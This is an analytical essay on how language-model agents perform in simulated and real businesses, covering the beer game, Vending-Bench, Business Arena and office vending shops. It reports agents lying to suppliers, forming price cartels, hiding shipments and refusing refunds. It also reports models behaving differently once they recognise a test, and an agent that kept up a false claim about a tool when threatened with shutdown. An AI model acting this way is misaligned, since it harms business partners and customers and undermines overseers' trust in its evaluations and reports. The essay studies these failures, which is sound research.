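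### Language models in the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had language models play all four positions in the beer game. They ran each model through the same 25-week game 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions.

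GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, ran up roughly twice the costs of the student teams in the game. Its successor, GPT-5 mini, had costs 33 percent lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had costs 77 percent lower. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and measures how much costs varied between runs of the same game.

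| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game's costs | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Beating the students is easy if student teams do as badly as Sterman's players did. Long and colleagues report that the models also made familiar mistakes, overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer already on order. They did so even though the game is commonly taught in management courses and their training data probably included descriptions of it. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise found short-sighted ordering and a bullwhip effect when language models played, although its agents made steadier decisions than people.

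Noise in the results does not explain these mistakes. In one test, Long and colleagues kept customer demand at exactly four cases a week, and the agents' orders still varied widely from run to run. Random slips do not explain the variation either, since it did not shrink when the researchers sampled 10 or even 100 answers for each decision and used the most common one.

Orders also varied more between runs as the weeks went by, although the agents could see their costs. Long and colleagues conclude that agents do not become reliable just by making repeated decisions. The growing variation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because small early differences in stock build up and would make the runs diverge even if the decisions got no worse.

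Some changes helped without any training. By blocking the largest panic orders, a spending limit cut costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 18 and 25 percent, respectively. But the more advanced models did worse with five weeks of demand history and an analysis of it than with the current figure alone. Information about inventory, which had helped Croson and Donohue's players, gave the models little benefit and often made the swings larger.

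Long and colleagues' experiments included no practice sessions like Fu and Gonzalez's. People remember their earlier games, but each of the 30 runs started afresh with the same weights, so all 30 were first games. An agent that kept notes between games might improve, but it would have to record the right lesson. Most of Sterman's players would have recorded the wrong one, because they believed customer demand was erratic.

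Long and colleagues changed the weights of Qwen-3 4B by training it on many simulated games with random demand, scoring each order by the costs that followed it through to the end of the game. They then tested the model on the standard game, with the usual delays and no extra information. Its average cost fell by 40 percent, from 1,585 to 952, so at least that much of the untrained model's cost was avoidable without faster results during the game. The model had lacked practice with business results in training, which a simulator can provide by repeating the game as often as necessary. But when the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone, the four together did worse than the untrained model.

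## Simulated businesses with a final score

Players of the beer game choose one number a week. In newer simulations, a language model runs a whole business, finding suppliers, bargaining with them, setting prices and dealing with complaints. Researchers can give many models the same shop, and therefore the same feedback, which they could never do with a real business. If the models' results then differ widely, the feedback can't be the reason, although differences in their earlier training might be.

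### How Vending-Bench works

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents and has also put some in charge of real shops.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 to keep the machine in its location. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes their replies overnight using real information about each firm. Goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them. A second agent fills the machine's 12 slots, collects the cash and changes the prices when the first agent tells it to. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for 10 days in a row.

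Once a day, the simulator works out how many of each item customers buy:

sales = base sales × price factor × weekday, month and weather factors × variety factor + noise

GPT-4o sets each item's base sales, reference price and price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. The variety factor raises sales for a good mix of products and can halve them if the machine offers too many products. The simulator then rounds the resulting sales figure and caps it at the number of items in the machine.

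Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and has base sales of eight a day at a reference price of $2, with an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.20, 10 percent higher, sales fall by about 15 percent to 6.8 a day, and daily profit rises from $8.00 to $8.16. If the noise resembles the Poisson variation described earlier, the agent would need about 82 days at each price just to confirm that sales had fallen. But an agent that never found the better price would earn only about $58 less over a year.

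Every morning, the agent gets a list of what customers bought, along with any new email. It can check its bank balance at any time. From its sales and what it paid for its stock, it can calculate its margin on an item the day after selling it, while the agent in the umbrella shop had to wait for the carrier's bill. It gets a single score only at the end of the run. The morning list covers only purchases, so it leaves out customers who found an empty slot.

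### The results of February 2025

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person play for five hours, which covered 67 simulated days. Like the models, the player knew nothing about the task beyond the instructions. The score was net worth, which counted cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold |
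|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| One human | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |

These models are long out of date, but their failures are still informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, yet in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that collapsed, usually in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its assistant to fill the machine. The goods weren't due until later that day, so the assistant reported an error, which the agent could have solved by waiting a few hours.

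In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. In its worst run, o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery. It later typed the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and then threatened the supplier with legal action every day, shortening the notice it gave until it reached one second.

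Slow feedback explains these collapses poorly, because the agents received information promptly, misread it and then acted on the misreading for weeks. The error message came immediately, an email announced the goods when they arrived, and checking the storage again would have shown whether they were there. In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't worked out how to stock the machine, blamed its poor sales on the location and began looking into permits for a new location. Sterman's players similarly blamed their customers.

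The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, but filling that context window does not seem to be why they stopped selling. Across averages for nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped. Nine averages are too few to rule out a fairly strong link, but other results also point against it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one.

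Good runs show that an agent with fixed weights can learn from daily reports. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked average daily sales for each product and discovered that weekends were busier, which the human player had missed. But it also wrote a long summary every day that it never read back, and it ordered new stock when it already had the goods in storage.

Backlund and Petersson came closest to testing whether consequences matter when they also varied the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. With no fee, the agent didn't sell more and seemed to get stuck waiting day after day. They suggest that it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost. With a $5 fee, every run ended within 100 days. The evidence is limited to one weak model with five runs at each setting, and a fee drains the agent's cash as well as giving it a reason to hurry.

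### Vending-Bench 2

*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, lasts a simulated year and includes changes based on Andon Labs' experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or try to change a deal after agreeing to it, and even honest ones expect the agent to bargain. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand expensive refunds at any time. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

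The prompt also states the target more plainly, telling the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year". Unsold stock counted toward the score in the first version but no longer does.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models to the rankings in September 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a later Andon Labs post, reports that in the newest results, from November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads and Claude Fable 5.2 is 12th. The table combines these sources and leaves out many models.

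| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Each average comes from only five or six runs, so small differences mean little. For example, the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is smaller than the $2,094 margin that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5 alone. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Grok 4.3, which lost nearly all of its $500, and Grok 4.7, which multiplied its $500 by 21. Both got the same reports every morning and waited equally long for a final score, so Grok 4.7 did better without getting faster feedback.

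Andon Labs attributes the best scores to steady tool use all year and good purchase prices, which the leading models get by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers. Fable 5.2 did badly on purchase prices. 新智元 reports that it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40 percent more for the same goods. For the drink in the earlier example, paying $1.40 instead of $1 would cost $3.20 a day at eight sales a day, 20 times as much as missing the best selling price. The agent's accounts would not show what it could have paid elsewhere. It could find out within days by emailing another supplier, but it didn't do this often enough.

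### Lies and price agreements

Some of the money comes from conduct that might later harm a real business. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, all three models it tested in September lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its old distributor's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for sodas but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price.

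GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents have machines at the same location and can email each other. Each agent's score is still its own balance. Futurism described an early game in which Claude formed a cartel, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Claude congratulated itself on its coordination. Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

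Newer models have not steadily improved or worsened in this respect. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Opus 4.8 an improvement on earlier Claude models and Fable 5 a step back. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports cartels in 9 of 12 runs for Fable 5 and 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time.

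The prompt for the competitive version can include a threat as well as a target. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on one of Anthropic's reports about its models, quotes a version that threatens less profitable agents with shutdown. The agents in these games also have rivals to collude with, so comparing the competitive version with the ordinary one can't isolate the effect of the threat.

These agents were good at finding what would raise their score. A false quote lowers a price within a day, and a refused refund saves money immediately. In a real shop, the supplier might discover the lie, the customer might never return, and a price agreement could lead to prosecution, but these consequences could come long after a one-year simulation ends. A high balance may therefore be partly due to the simulator leaving them out. Dishonesty doesn't seem necessary for a high score, though, since Andon Labs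 found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, which has the second-highest balance.

### Models that recognize the simulation

An agent may also behave differently because it has worked out that the shop isn't real. In that case its bad decisions might be weak evidence of how it would run a real one, and neither slow feedback nor poor business skill would explain them.

Records from several models show signs of this. Claude World, an unofficial website, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about "in-game time" and called the end-of-year message "the simulation". A slide from a talk by Andon Labs, published by AI Engineer (2026), quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

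新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 recognized the test and even recalled the paper about it, including the detail that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. When a supplier closed, the agent suspected a trap. It treated complaints as test questions and wondered whether the firms it dealt with were fake. Its suspicions were partly right, since Andon Labs did design suppliers that cheat or close and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs says the agent's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its low score.

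Recognizing that a business is simulated could raise or lower an agent's score. Knowing the demand formula should help the agent set prices, and ignoring fictional customers saves money. But an agent that suspects every supplier could end up placing small, expensive orders.

Tests outside business suggest that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

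Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, a closely related model, during simulated conversations. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43 percent of these conversations a judge model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices had changed, or in which direction. A business version of peralice's test would have one model run the same vending machine many times, with and without a line saying that it is simulated.

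It is hard to explain selling below cost as a result of the agent knowing it is in a game, because an agent scored by its bank balance still gains from checking that its prices exceed its costs. That knowledge is a better explanation for excessive caution and for callousness toward customers.

### Business Arena

A vending machine is a simple business with quick sales reports. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a harder one, deliberately including late results, misleading evidence and a changing market. Most of the team works at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Earlier simulations cover other types of business, such as the software company that an agent manages in CEO-Bench.

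The agent in Business Arena runs a shop that buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in other countries. It starts with $80,000 and trades for 30 simulated days, which represent a year of seasons and festivals. It can choose among 965 offers for 135 products, based on real Alibaba listings, and it competes with 60 scripted sellers. It has more than 60 tools, can write programs to automate its work, and decides when each day ends.

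The agent never sees the true demand, only indirect evidence such as search trends, festival calendars and news of market events, some of which is false. It has to pay for stock before it knows what will sell. Some suppliers overstate quality or understate delivery times, which the agent learns only after placing an order. Customers' payments can take time to arrive, competitors change their prices, and tariffs may rise. When a shipment sells badly, the cause could be the product, the country, the price or the market. Holding stock costs money, and the agent pays $200 a day in overhead even if it does nothing. At the end, unsold stock counts for 85 percent of what the agent paid.

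Pan and colleagues ran 15 models 10 times each. Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51 percent of runs lost money. Only GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 kept their starting capital in every run. The study predates GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, so today's best models may do better.

| Model | Average final net worth | Runs that kept the $80,000 | Average margin on orders | Average fines |
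|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 9 of 10 | 52% | $2,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 10 of 10 | 39% | under $100 |
| Fable 5 | $164,204 | 10 of 10 | 49% | $0 |
| Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | 4 of 10 | 33% | $6,200 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | 0 of 10 | 18% | $25,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | 1 of 10 | 30% | $39,600 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | 0 of 10 | 12% | $51,800 |

The fines are the clearest evidence about feedback. A seller needs a permit for certain products in certain countries, and the agent can look up the rules. The fine for the kth sale without a permit is

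fine = max($500, 15% of the order) × min(k, 5)

so small orders cost $500, then $1,000, and so on up to $2,500 for every further sale. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations per run. An agent that had missed the rule at first could have learned it from the first fine, or at the latest from the second, which was twice as large. Few real businesses get a signal so specific about what they did wrong, yet the agent went on selling illegally. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fines roughly equal its whole average loss of $39,200. For these two models, better attention to rules and fines that they could already see would have saved more than faster sales results could have.

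In one of MiniMax M2.5's runs, the agent recognized that delivery costs differed between countries, but then wrote a program that gave each product the same price in every country. As a result, 98 of its 142 orders sold for less than their full cost, including freight and tariffs. This is also an arithmetic mistake of the kind described earlier, since the agent had the figures before it set the prices.

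Stronger models make such mistakes less consistently. In a single run, Gemini 3.5 Flash calculated the full cost of delivering one product to Brazil and earned a margin of 31.5 percent, but underestimated the delivery cost of another product and sold it at a margin of −37 percent.

Missing feedback is a more plausible explanation for idle money. Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22 percent of its starting capital, and nothing in its accounts showed what the rest could have earned. But its accounts did show $200 in overhead leaving every day, and it had public evidence of which markets looked promising.

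Some agents did learn from bad results. On day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped its pricing program, sold off slow-moving goods, paused its advertising and wrote a new program that set prices to cover its costs. Running out of cash prompted a sensible recovery, but more than half the run had passed by then.

Results also varied between runs of the same model, even though every run used the same simulated market. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final net worth had a standard deviation of $66,641. Pan and colleagues found that differences between models account for about 65 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model account for the other 35 percent. As in the beer game, small early differences can grow. The ranking is fairly stable with 10 runs per model, but it might not hold in a different market.

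### A scripted strategy with the same information

To find out how much money an agent could have made, Pan and colleagues wrote trading strategies as ordinary programs. The programs used the same public tools as the agents and couldn't see hidden demand or future events. The best one finished with $436,195 in the same market, 2.3 times the best model's average. Its profit on the original $80,000 was 3.3 times the model's.

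The best program follows rules fixed in advance. It keeps a numerical estimate of how profitable each product is likely to be in each country. Before buying, it adds up supplier costs, shipping and tariffs, and checks whether it needs a permit. It starts with small purchases of many products. As orders come in, it updates its estimates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It then spends more on products that sell well and stops buying those that don't. Toward the end, it turns its stock back into cash.

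The program's results were as delayed and noisy as the models', yet it did much better in this market. As with Sterman's ordering rule, much of the loss therefore came from how the player used the available information.

How much is uncertain, because Pan and colleagues designed both the program and the simulator. They knew which public signals were reliable, how quickly evidence from sales built up and how much unsold stock would be worth at the end. They could build this knowledge into the program's rules without giving it access to the hidden demand figures. They could presumably also run their strategies many times and improve them. And $436,195 is the best result from a collection of strategies, which makes it a demanding standard for a model's average.

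This advantage doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Several of the other strategies, which took quite different approaches, also beat most of the models. In separate tests on 10 different simulated markets, a program that followed the evidence on demand and costs finished with an average of $144,069, compared with $65,816 for one that bought large quantities blindly and $35,697 for one that priced close to the purchase price. The first program's average beat the averages of 12 of the 15 models, though the models traded in a different market.

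The public evidence was also easy to use once an agent knew where to look. An estimate based on it had a correlation of 0.972 with the true ranking of opportunities. Reducing the evidence to three levels lowered the correlation only to 0.963, so an agent didn't need the designers' exact formulas. But when the estimate used only an average for each country, the correlation fell to 0.26. An agent had to know to look at each combination of product and country, which a designer would have known from the start.

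The comparison suggests that it was possible to do well despite the late results and that the models are weak, but it doesn't show why they are weak. The designers may have done better partly because they could practice on the simulator and learn from the feedback. A model trained on hundreds of such markets might have learned the same rules, as Qwen-3 4B learned to order better after training on the beer game.

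Neither Vending-Bench nor Business Arena directly tests the effect of delay, because neither varied the time between a decision and its result. Backlund and Petersson changed the starting balance, daily fee and context window size, while Pan and colleagues compared trading policies. Every run also started afresh, so the scores don't show whether an agent would do better in its second year than in its first.

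Pan and colleagues built tools that could support such an experiment. One traces each gain or loss back to the actions that produced it. Another saves the market, the agent's files and the contents of its context window at a chosen moment, so that researchers can restart from that state with a different decision. Researchers could start two copies of an agent from the same day, give one the traced gains and losses every evening, and leave the other with the ordinary accounts. If only the first copy then stopped selling below cost, missing feedback would be the better explanation for that mistake.

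## AI-run office shops in 2025

In the first Vending-Bench, a formula decides what customers buy, so nobody can ask for a discount. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees could message it at any time, including to ask for discounts. The shop lost money. The two companies described several of the agent's decisions in enough detail for readers to ask what it could have known beforehand and what it found out later.

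### A month in the lunchroom

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, its prompt included an instruction to make a profit by stocking popular products and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The agent could search the web, email wholesalers, change checkout prices, keep notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow, and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesalers.

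The agent therefore had a profit target and a threat from the first day, and it could look up what most goods cost, but it had no constant display of what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up from that December, lists such a display among the later improvements.

The agent did some of the work well. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It started a pre-order service after another employee suggested one, and it reordered products when they ran low. But over the month the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to TIME, which had early access to the results.

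Sonnet 3.7 is long out of date. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that within a year the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes. The early mistakes are a poor guide to what agents can do today, but they can still help identify causes.

### Irn-Bru and Coke Zero

One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. A web search would have shown the price. The sale would have made $85 before delivery and labor, about two-fifths of what the shop lost that month.

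Like the hotel's umbrella order, the missed sale did not appear in the accounts, so the agent had no loss to record in its notes. But missing feedback can't explain the refusal, because everything the agent needed was either in the customer's message or available through a single search. The agent may have doubted that the offer was serious, which would have been reasonable in that office, but it could have asked for payment in advance.

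The agent's mistake with Coke Zero was more excusable at first. It charged $3 a can beside an employee refrigerator that held the same drink for free, but it worked through text and couldn't see the refrigerator. Its sales figures wouldn't have helped much either, since a few weeks of slow sales could mean that the price was wrong, that people didn't like the drink, or nothing at all. Then a customer pointed out the problem, which was the kind of feedback that had helped people most in the experiments with simulated software projects. The agent kept charging $3, even though it no longer had to wait for sales results to learn of the problem. The mistake probably cost little.

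Missing feedback is a better explanation for the agent's handling of ordinary prices. It raised a price because of high demand only once that month, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. Anthropic counts making so few increases as poor management. But suppose the shop sold three of an item a day, and an 18 percent price increase, like the one for the fruit, cut sales by 18 percent. By the rule for counts used earlier, the shop would need about 150 days at each price to detect the drop. A human manager might have raised more prices on a hunch, but would not have learned much from a month of sales either.

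### Forty tungsten cubes

An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others joined in until it became an office craze. The agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. It then ordered about 40 and, TIME reports, sold most of them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus writes in *What Is Claude?* that cube sales reduced the shop's net worth by 17 percent on a single day in April. If the shop was worth about $1,000, the drop was about $170, or most of the month's loss.

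Slow or noisy results don't explain this mistake well. The agent could have asked for the wholesale price before quoting customers a price, and it learned the cost no later than when it placed the order. The loss was also easy to see without a statistical test, since it caused the steepest fall in the shop's value all month.

The size of the order limited what the agent could learn from results, though. By the time it lost money on the first cube, it already owned the rest. It could still have raised the price of any cube it had not yet promised to someone.

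The scaffolding probably contributed to the agent's selling below cost. The agent did not always see what it had paid, so it had to remember to look up the cost or find it in its notes, and Anthropic does not say whether the notes included it. If the cost was in the context window, selling below it was an arithmetic mistake, the first of the four classes described earlier. If not, the agent could have gotten the cost by sending one email.

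### The discount that came back

Employees talked the agent into issuing discount codes, and other employees used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that the agent often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as a complaint that a colleague had a code and the customer did not. Some employees made up codes, and Lewis-Kraus reports that one got 100 percent off.

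The agent also offered Anthropic employees a standing discount of 25 percent. With that discount, the shop loses money on an item unless the list price is at least a third higher than the cost:

0.75 × price > cost, so price > 1.33 × cost

An employee asked whether this made sense when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The agent called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced it would simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

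The employee's message was better feedback than a profit figure. It arrived while the discount was still in force and explained which decision was bad and why, so the agent did not have to work out which of its decisions was at fault. The agent's reply shows that it had the message in its context window and could work out a sensible remedy. If the only problem had been a lack of clear and timely feedback, the discounts should have stopped for good.

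The relapse has at least two possible explanations. One is a memory failure, which could come from the scaffolding or from how well the model used it. The plan may have dropped out of the context window without being written in the notes, or the agent may have written it down and never read it again. The other is that the plan was still in the window but the model gave more weight to the next customer's request, which would be the model's fault. Anthropic calls learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase but does not say what happened to this plan.

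The agent's notes were not always reliable. At the end of March, the agent began claiming to be a real person, and on April 1 it told employees it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. An agent may later treat a false note as fact.

Customers could also mislead the agent about what it had said before. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team responsible for the project, said a colleague got $200 out of the agent by claiming that it had promised a discount earlier. An agent with a reliable record of its promises could have checked that claim.

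A weaker version of the missing-feedback explanation is still possible. The employee's clear correction was not enough, but it appeared in the agent's context window only once, while requests for discounts kept coming. The agent might have stuck to its plan if every sale had come with a line showing the profit or loss, but nobody tried that with this agent.

### Happy Hour

By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers six language models and more than 500 users. Total sales exceeded $14,000, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly helped. A scheduled message prompted the agents every day to reflect on their goals and actions, which gave them regular chances to notice that something was wrong.

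In the report's most expensive example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a promotion called Happy Hour that priced everything at $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. When another customer saw nothing in stock worth buying and asked for credit to use later, the agent offered $50 of credit for $1.

A third customer then asked to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first treated this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000. The customer told it to do the math correctly, and it agreed to $50,000 of credit. Moments later it let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000.

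The agent began its replies with two scores out of 10 for the customer, one for trust and one for business, because a customer had asked for them in every message. The person offered $50 of credit for $1 scored 9 on both, and the person who got $50,000 of credit scored 10. Andon Labs thought the agent seemed far more focused on improving these scores than on making a profit.

Every reply came with two scores, so the feedback was immediate and plentiful. But the agent made the scores up, and they were high for customers who were costing the shop a great deal of money. The bank balance could also have been misleading, because selling credit brings in cash immediately, while the cost of supplying the goods comes only when customers spend the credit. If Andon Labs is right about what the agent was pursuing, quick but false scores had displaced slower, accurate feedback, much as weekly takings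 hid the loss in the umbrella shop.

However, the agent didn't have to wait for the true result, because simple subtraction shows that selling $50 of credit for $1 loses money. It is also unclear how much the scores affected its offers. The agent might have made the same offers just to please its customers, with the scores only reflecting its enthusiasm. To find out, Andon Labs would have had to run the same conversations with and without the scores.

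The promotion ended after someone asked whether it was financially viable. The agent then estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It could have made much the same calculation before it offered a Cybertruck. When it asked Andon Labs for guidance, its message still put the high customer ratings first and described the $1,000 for the credits as a "major cash injection". The agent eventually canceled the orders.

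Andon Labs found more generally that it helped to remind an agent of its profit goal and tell it to consider whether its plans were feasible. Reminders from staff or well-meaning customers helped offset the constant requests for favors. The report gives no measurements of the effect. If the reminders did work, the problem can't have been only a lack of sales information, because the reminders contained none. This resembles Tversky and Kahneman's view that incentives help people by focusing their attention. But telling an agent to consider feasibility is also advice about what to do next, so any benefit may not come from the reminder of the goal alone.

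The report also describes a single exchange in which an Andon Labs employee threatened an agent running on GPT-5. The agent had claimed to have a tool that filled shopping carts on Amazon, and it invented technical details when the employee questioned this. The employee then warned that the company might replace the agent's model or shut the agent down. In response to the threat, the agent agreed to stop preparing carts, but it still did not admit that the tool had never existed.

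### Trained to be helpful

Both companies suspect that the models' training was a major cause. Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. In December, Anthropic compared the agents' business decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice". Andon Labs wrote that its agents had clearly been trained as helpful chatbots and would go to great lengths to satisfy users at the expense of the business.

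Developers train chat models partly on people's judgments of their replies, and people often prefer replies that give them what they asked for. A model that learns to give people what they ask for will be a pleasant assistant, but it may give away stock when it runs a shop. On this account, feedback contributed to the problem during training, before the shop opened. Getting bank statements sooner would not undo the habit, though it might prompt the agent to resist it.

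The explanation fits the discounts, the free items and the Happy Hour credits. Andon Labs' agents sometimes gave discounts even when their instructions told them not to, so they weren't simply unaware of the policy. The explanation also fits the refusals by the agent in Anthropic's office, which turned down employees who tried to order illegal drugs or asked how to make harmful substances. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but they had not trained this one to refuse discounts.

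Poor business judgment or unreliability explains some of the agent's mistakes better than helpfulness does. An agent eager to please would have ordered the Irn-Bru for the customer who offered $100 for it, and would have listened to the customer who complained about the Coke Zero. For a time, the agent also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

Anthropic also thought many of the mistakes very likely came from missing scaffolding. It suggested better search tools, more careful prompts, structured reflection on how the business was doing, and software to keep track of customers. A record of past conversations could have exposed the false claim about a promised discount, and displaying the cost beside each price would have made the loss on the cubes obvious.

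Andon Labs describes a case in which the scaffolding was clearly at fault. Its software identified Slack users to the agents only by name. Some people copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Even a much better model would have struggled to tell the two profiles apart.

Missing tools are a weaker explanation for Happy Hour, because the agent itself had named both the $50 and the $1. Anthropic's shop did better in the project's second phase, but the company had changed the model, the tools and the instructions, so the improvement does not show how much the tools mattered.

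### Colleagues as customers

Many of the customers were trying to make the agent fail. When Anthropic published its results, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that his first thought had been about gullibility, and in *Project Vend* he asked whether Anthropic could trust its own staff not to trick the machine. Andon Labs reports that people usually tried to fool its agents several times a day at every location. It welcomed this as a free safety test but acknowledged that it made the shops less realistic. The tungsten craze was a joke from the start, and an employee's identity was forged for fun, which few shopkeepers experience.

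A Wall Street Journal experiment suggests that customers strongly affect how well an agent runs a shop. In late 2025, the newspaper let an agent run a vending machine in its newsroom, at first with Sonnet 3.7, the same model as in Anthropic's original shop. While only a handful of colleagues could message it, the agent followed the rules strictly. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent, until it accepted that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 and announced a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

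Delayed feedback probably doesn't explain the change, because there is no sign that sales information came more slowly after the other journalists arrived. But the agent then faced more pressure and had more text to process. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that it may have lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. The newsroom experiment can't separate this possible effect from the pressure of 70 people trying to get free snacks.

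Simulations had not prepared the agents for such customers. The notes to Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Andon Labs' founders, describe real people as "out of distribution" for simulated agents, meaning real people differ from anything the agents meet in the simulator.

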